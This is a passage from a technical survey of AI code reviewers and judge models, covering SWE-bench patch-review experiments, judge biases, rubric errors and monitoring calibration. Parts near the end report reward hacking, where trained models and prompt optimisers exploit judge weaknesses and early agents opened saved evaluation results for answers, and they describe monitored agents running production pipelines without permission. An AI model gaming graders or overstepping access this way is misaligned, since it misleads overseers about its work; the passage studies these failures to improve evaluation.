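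These are the strengthened tests that rejected about a fifth of previously accepted patches. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. In one Django task, the "Save as new" button was supposed to appear for anyone with permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change existing records. The original tests included no user who could add records but not change them, so the patch passed.

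The new tests can also be too strict because they derive from the reference patch. For example, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data, and the reference patch happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required that limit, although it appears nowhere in the issue. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with tests of this kind, and corrected them.

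### The Claude 5.5 experiment

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) used the strengthened tests to measure reviewers. Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5, reviewed 90 Django patches that coding agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Each model reviewed every patch once at each of three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews.

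A patch counted as wrong if it passed the original tests but failed the strengthened ones, and as correct if it passed both. This gave 60 wrong and 30 correct patches. After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules and changed 11. Eight "wrong" patches became correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail the issue didn't specify and one because the test itself was broken. Three "correct" patches became wrong because the researchers could name an input that the reference patch handled and the agent's patch didn't. The final count was 55 wrong and 35 correct.

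Changing labels after the reviews are done can favor the reviewer, especially if researchers recheck only the cases where it disagreed with the label. Shen and colleagues checked every label and changed some in each direction. They also report results under the original labels, where Opus does somewhat worse but the outcome of every planned test is the same.

The reviewer worked in a container without internet access. It had the issue text and the repository with the patch applied, and it could read files, run commands and write its own tests. It couldn't see the scoring tests, the reference patch or the coding agent's messages. For every task, the reviewer was instructed in the same general terms to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. It had no task-specific rubric and couldn't abstain. A review without a usable verdict counted as a rejection,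 as happened with 15 reviews by Sonnet and Haiku.

The researchers publicly registered their plan for Opus before its main reviews began. They predicted that Opus would accept fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, that it would accept at most 15 percentage points more at medium than at high, and that medium would cost at least 30% less. They never registered the plan for Sonnet and Haiku, and they replaced its hypotheses after seeing the data, so those results are exploratory, as is the later analysis of the reviewers' reasons.

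Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has a model review each change before it leaves the coding agent, and Zhang works for the same firm. Wang reported no competing interest. The labels, verdicts, costs and analysis code are public, but the full transcripts aren't.

### How many wrong patches got through

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
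|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

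Being able to explore the repository and run code did not make these reviewers reliable. Even at the strictest setting, they accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

The first two predictions for Opus held. High effort caught 13 wrong patches that low effort had accepted, while the reverse happened only once. Medium and high effort disagreed about three wrong patches. But medium cost only 20% less than high, short of the predicted 30%. For Sonnet and Haiku, medium was much cheaper than high, but the researchers couldn't show that it was nearly as accurate.

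The low rate of false alarms is partly misleading. In 18 reviews at low effort, Opus produced no visible reasoning and passed the patch. Six of those patches were wrong. The other 12 were correct, so Opus got credit for accepting them although it had probably checked very little.

Repeating a review doesn't seem to help much. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and reached the same verdict on all of them, but a test this small can't rule out the verdict changing in up to about 16% of cases.

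Adding a second model helps somewhat more. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but both rejected the same 22. A team that rejected a patch whenever either model did would still accept 21 of the 55 wrong patches, or 38%, and would probably also reject more of the correct ones.

### What the reviewer does to a stream of patches

These error rates don't show what share of accepted patches would be correct in use, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many wrong ones. Among all the Django patches in the SWE-ABS data that passed the original tests, the strengthened tests reject 16.7%. If 1,000 such patches arrive, 833 are correct and 167 are wrong. Opus at high effort then gives these results:

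| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 785 | 48 | 833 |
| Wrong | 76 | 91 | 167 |
| Total | 861 | 139 | 1,000 |

Adding a reviewer raises the share of merged patches that are correct from 83.3% to about 91.2% (785 of 861). The reviewer removes more than half of the wrong patches for about $120. But about a third of its rejections are mistaken, so a coding agent that rewrites every rejected patch will often rework good code.

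At the example costs in the section on abstention, accepting a patch requires a 90% chance that it is correct. Patches that Opus accepts at high effort barely meet that standard, and those it accepts at low effort fall short, with 87.5% correct. The sample has only 55 wrong patches, so the actual false success rate at high effort could plausibly be from 33% to 58%, which would put the share of accepted patches that are correct at anywhere from about 93% down to 89%.

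As with the Google judge, the share of accepted patches that are correct also depends on how many of the incoming patches are wrong. If half are wrong, only 67.5% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort are correct.

### Defects described but accepted

A reviewer could reject a wrong patch by luck, after objecting to something harmless in it. To check for this, the researchers had language models compare each review with a description of the defect that made the patch wrong. In the 205 rejections of wrong patches, the reviewer named that defect in 146, part of it in 23 and something else in 36.

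In 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews, the reviewer also gave a reproduction that another person could check, either a specific input with its output or a command it had run with the result. A reproduction shows only how the program behaves, so somebody still has to decide whether that behavior is acceptable.

Twenty-seven reviews rejected a correct patch. Only 16 of all the rejecting reviews lacked a reproduction, so at least 11 of these 27 included one. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer had found a real defect that was also in the reference patch, which the project's developers had merged. In five others, the defect was real but outside what the issue asked for. The model coders found only one case in which the claimed defect didn't occur.

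The opposite mistake was more common. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the very defect that made it wrong and passed the patch anyway. Combining these with the rejections shows how often each reviewer found the defect and how often it acted on the finding:

| Model and effort | Described the defect and rejected | Described the defect but accepted | Didn't fully describe the defect |
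|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 12 | 11 | 32 |
| Opus, medium | 21 | 12 | 22 |
| Opus, high | 22 | 14 | 19 |
| Sonnet, low | 13 | 12 | 30 |
| Sonnet, medium | 18 | 9 | 28 |
| Sonnet, high | 22 | 12 | 21 |
| Haiku, low | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Haiku, medium | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| Haiku, high | 17 | 16 | 22 |

In total, the reviewers described the defect in 257 of 495 reviews of wrong patches but rejected the patch in only 146 of those 257. At high effort, Opus described the defect in 36 of the 55 patches. If it had rejected all 36, along with the eight it rejected for other or incomplete reasons, it would have accepted 11 wrong patches instead of 25.

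Finding a defect and deciding whether it matters are separate steps because they depend on different information. A reviewer can find a defect by reading and running the code, but has to know what the task requires to decide whether the defect matters. Users rarely specify in an issue what should happen in every case.

Another Django task from Yu and colleagues shows how this can happen. The issue asked the developers to pass the PostgreSQL database password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another and whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail if somebody has stored the password as a number. Two reviewers could both read the code correctly and still disagree about these patches. One might reasonably accept them because passwords are nearly always text, while another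 might reject them because they fail on numbers.

### Writing the decision into the rubric

The instruction to fail a patch for "a functional defect that matters" leaves the reviewer to decide whether a defect matters, and it may decide differently each time. A rubric can settle this before grading if its items are specific enough. If an item only required that "The patch passes the password in an environment variable", a judge could notice that numeric passwords cause an error and still mark the item as met. With the item "A password stored as the number 12345 reaches PostgreSQL without an error", the judge would have to fail the patch. If the rubric's author doesn't care about numeric passwords, the author should write that in the rubric too, so that no patch fails over them.

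The rubric's author can also use the reference patch to prevent false alarms. If the accepted solution leaves a known fault in place, the rubric can mark that fault as outside the task. A judge given only the issue cannot determine which faults the developers were willing to leave unfixed.

Some defects will not be covered by any rubric item. Before giving a verdict, the judge could list each defect it found, with a reproduction, and name the rubric item it violates, if any. If no item covers a defect, the patch could go to a person.

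The experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could help. In 163 of the 290 wrong acceptances, the reviewer raised a specific concern about how the code worked. Sending all of these to a person would have cut the overall share of wrong patches accepted without human review from 59% to 26%. But the researchers didn't analyze the comments on correct patches that reviewers had accepted, so it's unknown how many correct patches would also need human review. They also didn't test a rubric, and a judge told that every recorded concern would trigger an escalation might record fewer concerns.

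### Are the wrong patches really wrong?

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable decisions. After the Opus reviews were complete, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether each issue required the behavior that the failing test checked. The answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches:

| Does the issue require the tested behavior? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus, low | Accepted by Opus, high |
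|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| Not assessed | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last row contains the three patches whose labels the researchers corrected to "wrong". These patches fail no tests, so there was no tested behavior to assess.

Leaving out the 32 patches in the "no" row reduces false success for Opus from 67% to 57% at low effort and from 45% to 35% at high effort. The improvement from low to high effort is still about as large, but the remaining 23 patches are too few to rule out chance. On those 23, the researchers could not confirm either prediction about accuracy for any of the three models.

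Counting the 32 as correct would instead make the reviewer look too strict. Opus at high effort rejected 15 of them, so its false alarms would rise from 2 of 35 to 17 of 67, or 25%. The experiment can't establish how lenient the reviewer is until somebody decides what those tasks required.

A defect that the issue doesn't mention can still be a good reason to reject a patch. Most maintainers would expect new code not to crash on unusual input, but few issues say so. The 32 cases therefore probably include both tests that are too strict and real defects that the issue's author had no reason to mention. People need to read each case to tell which are which, and the researchers list this as the first task for future work.

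### Remembered fixes

All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from before 2024, so a current model may have seen the official fixes in training. To test for this, the researchers gave Opus only the issue text and asked it to write the fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the official fixes' changed lines that don't appear in the issue text, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them.

Remembering the right answer might be expected to help a reviewer spot a wrong one. Instead, Opus accepted more wrong patches when it remembered the fix:

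| Opus effort | Wrong patches accepted, fix fully remembered | Wrong patches accepted, fix partly remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

Opus also accepted wrong patches more often when its review seemed to rely on memory of the fix. Models labeled 107 of its 270 reviews as relying on memory. In those reviews, Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%), compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the others.

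One possible explanation is that Opus compared the patch with the fix it remembered instead of testing it against the issue. A plausible-but-wrong patch often looks like the real fix with a condition missing, so it could easily pass that comparison. But the wrong patches for issues with well-remembered fixes may also have been harder to catch. The groups contain only 28 and 26 patches, and a second run of the memory test would have moved 9 of the 67 issues from one group to the other.

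If memory does make the reviewer more lenient, it may do better on new private code than it did here.

### Models as coders

Claude models also produced much of the evidence about the reviewers' reasons. Opus described the defects, and Sonnet checked the descriptions. Both then sorted the reviews without being told which model had written them, and Opus settled the disagreements covered by their written rules. No person checked the results. An AI agent running on Opus wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper, which the authors then reviewed.

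Opus and Sonnet could agree because they share blind spots with each other and with the reviewers. Even they reached a kappa of only 0.20 when coding whether a false alarm went beyond the purpose of the change.

One internal check suggests that the count of 146 well-founded rejections is, if anything, too low. The coders assessed the claims in 27 rejections of wrong patches without knowing that the patches were wrong, and judged that 24 reported a real defect within the scope of the issue. Five of those 24 had been counted as naming something else in the earlier comparison with the known defects, but a patch can have more than one defect, and a reviewer that finds a different one is still right to reject it.

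This sorting doesn't affect the verdicts. Even if the coders were wrong about half of the 111 acceptances, more than 50 reviews would still have described the defect and accepted the patch.

### Other judges and other languages

Judges from other companies accept many wrong patches too. Li gave three of them only the issue and the patch, with no access to the repository. The patches came from the 35 agent versions described earlier, and those labeled wrong had failed the ordinary SWE-bench tests. The median error rates across the 35 versions were:

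| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer wrong patches, but it also rejected more correct ones. The medians also don't show how much the results varied. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of wrong patches, depending on the version of the coding agent.

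The judges were worst on the hardest tasks. Their acceptance rate for wrong patches was 38 to 48 percentage points higher on tasks that no other version had solved than on tasks that every other version had solved. These errors can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. In one comparison of two versions, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol.

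Some reviewers also fail to accept correct patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* includes 61 correct patches, 38 of them in languages other than Python. When given an organized but unchecked list of possible omissions, three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61. Llama-3.1-8B mostly rejected the rest, while GPT-4.1 abstained on 40.

When the reviewers received the official test results instead, they accepted 49, 61 and 61 of the correct patches. In every remaining false rejection that the researchers inspected, the reviewer wrote that the tests had failed but cited a real, easily checked record showing that they had passed. If a test result settles a rubric item, a program should record the verdict without using a model to interpret the result.

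In the same study, patches that still failed a generated test were wrong 82% of the time, while patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. About 30% of all patches that changed any code were correct, so a passing test was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. Both test-based figures rest on only about 20 patches, but they are a reason to treat a reviewer's failing reproduction test as stronger evidence than a passing one.

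A judge's instructions also affect which mistakes it makes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected correct programs. Asking them to explain their verdict and propose a fix made them accept fewer wrong programs but reject more correct ones. The paper suggests running the original code and the proposed fix on additional tests. If both satisfy the requirements, the model's objection was probably mistaken.

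Tests with deliberately inserted bugs can make reviewers look much better than they are. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 small changes in TypeScript, Python and Go. Software had inserted a familiar kind of bug into each change, such as a missing check for an empty value. The models had to give the line numbers and an input that would trigger the failure. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on these changes but only 0.066 on 50 real pull requests.

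The inserted bugs were in changes with a median of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that size explains most of the drop, but nearly all the small changes were artificial and nearly all the large ones were real, so the data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of using artificial bugs. Raj works for VibeOps, which sells a code reviewer, and the models used its prompt.

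The score of 0.066 is probably too low as well, because the researchers counted all the code that a bug fix removed or changed as buggy, although developers often tidy up other code in the same pull request. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, for which people had written the expected comments.

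## Known errors of judge models

A reviewer that accepts half of all wrong patches could be guessing, or it could be making the same mistakes every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these possibilities by treating a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Having the judge grade the same patch many times and averaging the scores reduces noise, which changes from run to run, but not bias, which pushes the score in the same direction every time. If a judge gives a patch an extra point for being long, the average of ten grades still includes that point.

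### Order, length and family

Researchers noticed several biases soon after they began using language models as judges. A judge's choice between two answers can depend on their order, and a judge tends to favor answers it wrote itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traces both biases to work from 2023. Researchers also found that judges tend to prefer long answers. Most of this work used ordinary text.

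In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one wrong, and showed every pair in both orders. A judge influenced only by the code would be equally accurate in each order. Qwen3-4B, a small model, picked the correct program in 67.5% of code-generation pairs when it came first and 75.4% when it came second. Order made little difference on easy tasks (91.2% and 91.8%) but a larger one on hard tasks (39.9% and 52.1%). It seems to have the most influence when the judge can't identify the correct program from the code.

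Zhao and colleagues then left the code unchanged and added a note to the prompt that described the two programs differently. These are Qwen3-4B's results for code generation:

| What the note says about the first program | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Your own model family wrote it | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| A well-known model wrote it | 70.0% | 75.7% |
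| It is extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |
| It is a refined revision of a draft | 76.7% | 65.5% |

A note that makes the judge favor the first program raises accuracy when that program is correct and lowers it when it is wrong. The word "refined" shifted accuracy by more than nine percentage points in each direction. But averaged over both orders, accuracy was 71.1% with that note and 71.5% without it, so reporting only the average would hide the bias.

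The judge was less likely to choose a program described as detailed, the opposite of the usual length bias. A note about length is different from a longer program, but the result is a reason not to assume that every judge is biased toward longer programs.

The judges in the most detailed results have only three or four billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable answer to only about 44% of inputs. If that judge was Qwen3-4B, the accuracy figures must exclude the other inputs, and the results for the two orders may cover somewhat different pairs. But a larger GPT model's accuracy at picking the correct unit test also fell, from 77.5% to 62.5%, when a note said that the correct one came with rich formatting and trivia.

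Anyone comparing two patches can correct for the effect of their order by asking the judge twice, with the patches swapped the second time, and recording a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judge calls. Patch order can't affect a judge that grades one patch at a time, although the order of files or rubric items in its prompt could still affect the grade. Notes about where a patch came from are easier to deal with, since the judge doesn't need them and software can remove them.

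Hiding the author's name may not remove family bias, because a judge could still favor code written in a familiar style. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) checks for this by having judges from two companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, score the same 30 pieces of work. Suppose Sonnet gives Anthropic models' code an average of 8 and OpenAI models' code a 7, while GPT-5 gives them 7 and 6. Sonnet's scores are higher, but the gap between the two groups is one point for both judges, so neither favors its own family relative to the other judge. If GPT-5 instead gave both groups a 7, one of the judges might be biased, or the two might value different qualities. Test results could help distinguish these explanations, but the scores alone couldn't. Thirty pieces of work are also too few to detect a small bias.

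### What judges reward and developers don't

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduced a framework, TRACE, and examined whether judges can predict which of two outputs a developer will choose. The study tested 13 judges on about 500 real choices in each of three settings: code completion in an editor, requested edits to selected code, and chat. Seven judges were general-purpose models, four were trained specifically to judge, and two were reward models, which score each output separately.

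The best judge in each setting did only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance, which is 50%. Even this counts only stable verdicts, meaning those that didn't change when the researchers swapped the two outputs:

| Setting | Best judge, stable verdicts | Best judge, all verdicts | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
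| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

Some judges scored far below 50% in the middle column, so it apparently counts a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the outputs. If so, GPT-5 gave stable verdicts on about 86% of the completion pairs. Atla Selene 1 Mini did so on only 30% of the chat pairs, so being trained to judge didn't remove its order bias. The best results for completions and edits in this column come from reward models, which are never given the two outputs together.

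The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the developer's choice. It covers only 30 examples per setting, so it's imprecise, but it suggests that no judge could get close to 100%, because developers choose partly by taste.

To find out what the judges valued, Mittal and colleagues collected about ten qualities for each setting, some proposed by a language model and some drawn from engineers' explanations of their own choices. GPT-5.1 marked which output in each pair was better on each quality. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weight given to each quality. Across the three settings, eight qualities had significantly different weights. The main differences were:

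| Setting | Judges care more than developers about | Judges care less than developers about |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Whether the code's logic matches the task | Explicit, clear code |
| Requested edits | No general pattern reported | Explicit, clear code |
| Chat | Explanations of the code | Solutions suited to the specific problem |

In one completion task, the program had to count the consecutive earlier days on which a stock's price was no higher than today's. One version stated the first day's result explicitly, and the other let the loop compute it. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the other. The usual length bias did appear in chat, where judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones.

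Weighing logic more heavily than clarity may be reasonable when judging patches, since a clear patch that doesn't work is useless. The results are a stronger argument against asking a judge which patch is better overall, because its answer depends on weights that nobody chose. With a rubric that has fixed weights and blockers, the judge decides only whether each item is met. The newest judges in this study date from 2025, and later ones may weigh these qualities differently.

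### Code that looks careful but fails

Some judges give generous scores to broken code that looks like a careful engineer's work. Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports this error in the company's own diff-only judge. On 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the judge's average score for patches that had failed their tests ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 out of 1, depending on which model had written them.

Failed patches from stronger models might deserve higher scores because they come closer to working. To reduce this effect, Faros looked only at patches that had passed none of a task's tests. Among these, the highest average score, 0.86, went to a model that had solved 16% of the tasks, while a model that had solved 33% scored lower.

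The scores also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent. Those by GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and 0.40, respectively.

Faros tried to find the cause of the inflated scores by editing failed patches without fixing them. Models with inflated scores wrote more comments, but adding or removing comments changed the scores by less than 0.01. These models also used more logging and error handling, but adding these to 149 Python patches lowered the average score by 0.05, mainly because the patches then went beyond the task. Faros concludes by elimination that the judge responds to the overall way a model structures its code. This is still a guess, because no experiment changed the structure itself.

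There are other possible explanations. A harness can affect how close a failed patch is to correct, as well as its style. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict, so a few of the "failed" patches may have deserved their high scores. Faros sells evaluations that use this judge, and no outside group appears to have repeated the study. The result about comments may not apply to other judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that text inside code, and therefore inside a diff, can influence the verdicts of older models.

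The audit is useful whatever the cause, because any team with some test results can group its failed patches by author and compare their scores. Faros now treats two models as tied if their average scores differ by less than 0.07, which corresponds to about ten percentage points in tasks solved. For closer comparisons, it runs tests on a small sample to estimate how much the judge inflates each model's scores, then subtracts that amount. A bias that raises all of one agent's scores equally does little harm when a team chooses among that agent's attempts at a single task.

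### Overlooked parts of a rubric item

A judge can also accept a rubric item after checking only part of it. Peng and colleagues' rubric-checking benchmark has 2,458 cases, 843 of them on coding. GPT-5.4 did best of 18 models on the coding cases, with a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, close to human annotators' average of 90.5% against the final labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%.

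A judge with a good overall score can still be weak on one kind of item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% on items about the requested outcome but only 72.1% on items about the agent's use of tools. The leading models also erred in different directions on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Opus sometimes overlooked missing steps. A team should therefore test a judge on the kinds of items it plans to use, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

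The most detailed breakdown of overlooked requirements comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a rubric item as met but three stronger models all disagreed. GPT-5.4 described each error, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. The answers were about medicine and science, so the examples below are invented to show what the four most common errors might look like in the `fetch()` task:

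| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts one part of a double requirement | 32.9% | The item asks for a timeout and a test, but the patch has no test |
| The judge matches the topic, not the exact claim | 21.1% | The item asks for a test that sets a timeout, but the new test only has "timeout" in its name |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 17.9% | The item asks the documentation to give the default, but only the code does |
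| The judge overlooks a missing reason or qualification | 16.6% | The item asks for a comment explaining the 30-second default, but the comment only repeats the number |

A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The rubric's author therefore has to guard against the same kinds of error even with a better judge. Splitting double requirements deals with the errors in the first row. For those in the second row, the second reader can check whether the cited test sets a timeout. Requiring a citation should help with those in the third, because a judge that has inferred something will have no line to quote.

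### Changes from run to run and prompt to prompt

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict, and the size of the effect depends on the material being graded. The strict prompt that had uneven effects on Peng and colleagues' coding items changed no model's score on research reports by more than 4 points. Putting several rubric items in one call, which hurt accuracy on coding, had only small, mixed effects on the reports. The reports were about a seventh as long as the coding sessions, which may explain both differences. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, or roughly 170 coding items, so a difference of two or three points could come from a few cases.

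Because wording affects a judge's verdicts, teams often adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with people, but that agreement may not hold on other code. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt tuned on 15 directories of code matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A team needs to keep some labeled patches out of the tuning and use them only to measure the finished judge.

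A judge can change its verdict between runs even when the prompt is fixed. The usual remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that this improved scores more on coding than on research reports, and that most of the gain came within the first three to five votes.

The gain from majority voting levels off because voting helps only on items the judge usually gets right. Suppose a judge gets one rubric item right in 70% of runs. A majority of three independent runs will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. But if the judge gets another item right in only 30% of runs, perhaps because it keeps missing the second half of the requirement, a majority of three will be right 22% of the time, and a majority of five only 16%. Voting makes the judge more consistent, including on items it usually gets wrong.

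### Averaging different models

One judge model may not make the same mistakes as another. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares repeated runs of one model with averages across several models. The researchers took real coding sessions and used a language model to insert failures, such as exposed passwords or files deleted without permission. Sixteen models then read 2,904 of these sessions and used a written rubric to rate each failure's severity from 1 to 10.

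The judge models differed in how severely they graded, and the differences depended on the case. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed real data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, although that kind of token is publicly visible anyway.

| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token |
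|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of the three judges | 6 | 3.7 |

Averaging judges' scores cancels errors only if some scores are too high and others too low. This was the case for the token, where the average score was 1.7 points from the reference, while individual scores were off by 2.3 points on average. For the pipeline, all three scores were too low, so the average score was off by 2 points, the same as the average error of the individual scores.

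Over the whole dataset, averaging different models consistently did better than repeating one, because repetition removed a judge's noise but not its bias. The strongest models also had little noise. Even among weaker models, a second call to a different model nearly always helped more than a second call to the same one. Two cheap models often did better than a single run of an expensive one. Apollo's suggested cheap pair costs about $0.04 per session, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8.

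The gain depends on how closely the models' errors are related. Apollo subtracted each model's score from the reference score and compared these errors between models. The correlation was as high as 0.78 within the Claude family and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no such pattern. Models from one company probably share training data and methods, which could make them judge severity similarly.

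If two judges' errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, averaging their scores multiplies that standard deviation by √((1 + r) / 2). This reduces it by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 6% if the correlation is 0.78. Adding a second Claude model to the first may therefore double the cost and change little. All of Apollo's best combinations included more than one model family.

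Adding more models improved the ranking only modestly. The rank correlation with the reference scores, where 1 means an identical ordering of the sessions, was 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone, 0.91 with GPT-5.5 added and 0.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as well. Apollo chose these combinations on the same data it used to measure them, so the gain on new sessions would probably be smaller.

A more serious limitation is that the reference scores also came from language models. Several models graded, reviewed and corrected each reference score, with full knowledge of the inserted failure. The researchers refined this process until they agreed with 99 of 100 scores they checked by hand. The study still measures agreement with other models, so a bias shared by all the models would look like accuracy. Averaged scores from several models may have had an advantage because the reference also came from several models.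 The severity ratings are also weak evidence of how well these judges would decide whether a patch is correct.

Results on yes/no rubric items also favor mixing judges from different model families. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding items. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, other models repeated nearly all of one judge's confident errors, so a second model won't necessarily catch a particular mistake. Flagging disagreements between judges may be more useful than averaging their verdicts. If two families disagree about a blocker, the patch can go to a person.

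### Training and selecting on a judge's score

All of these errors do more harm when a judge's score decides which work is kept. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task, and both their true quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring attempt will score about 2.5 points above the average attempt, with half of that lead coming from better quality and half from judging error. Choosing that attempt still helps, as selection did with the rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues, but its score overstates its quality. A fair estimate of that quality requires running tests or having a different judge grade the attempt again.

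Reinforcement learning can amplify the effect of a judge's biases. The model produces answers, the judge scores them, and training gradually makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. If the judge rewards answers for merely touching on the right topic, the model can raise its score by doing more of that. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards.

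Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They trained copies of a small Qwen model using either the weak judge or the stronger one described above, then checked the answers with a panel of three leading models that had played no part in the training. At regular intervals, they looked at the rubric items for which the model had just begun to receive credit and counted those that the whole panel rejected:

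| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. The panel can make mistakes, but the drop on HealthBench makes it unlikely that the panel was just too strict.

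A team could stop training when an independent panel's score stops rising, but running three extra judges is expensive. As a cheaper signal, Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

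A stronger judge doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, other judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they were given the rubric, and otherwise preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A coding agent trained on a rubric that lists only things to add could similarly learn to write bloated patches, so the rubric should include items that fail a patch for unrelated changes or broken behavior.

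Optimization can find a judge's weaknesses without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its scores. The judge gave great weight to certain terms, so the system made the agent include them in every explanation, which raised the scores but added nothing of substance. In some early runs, agents could also open saved results from previous evaluations, which in effect gave them the answers. Blocking access to these files prevents the second problem, but detecting the first requires an independent check.

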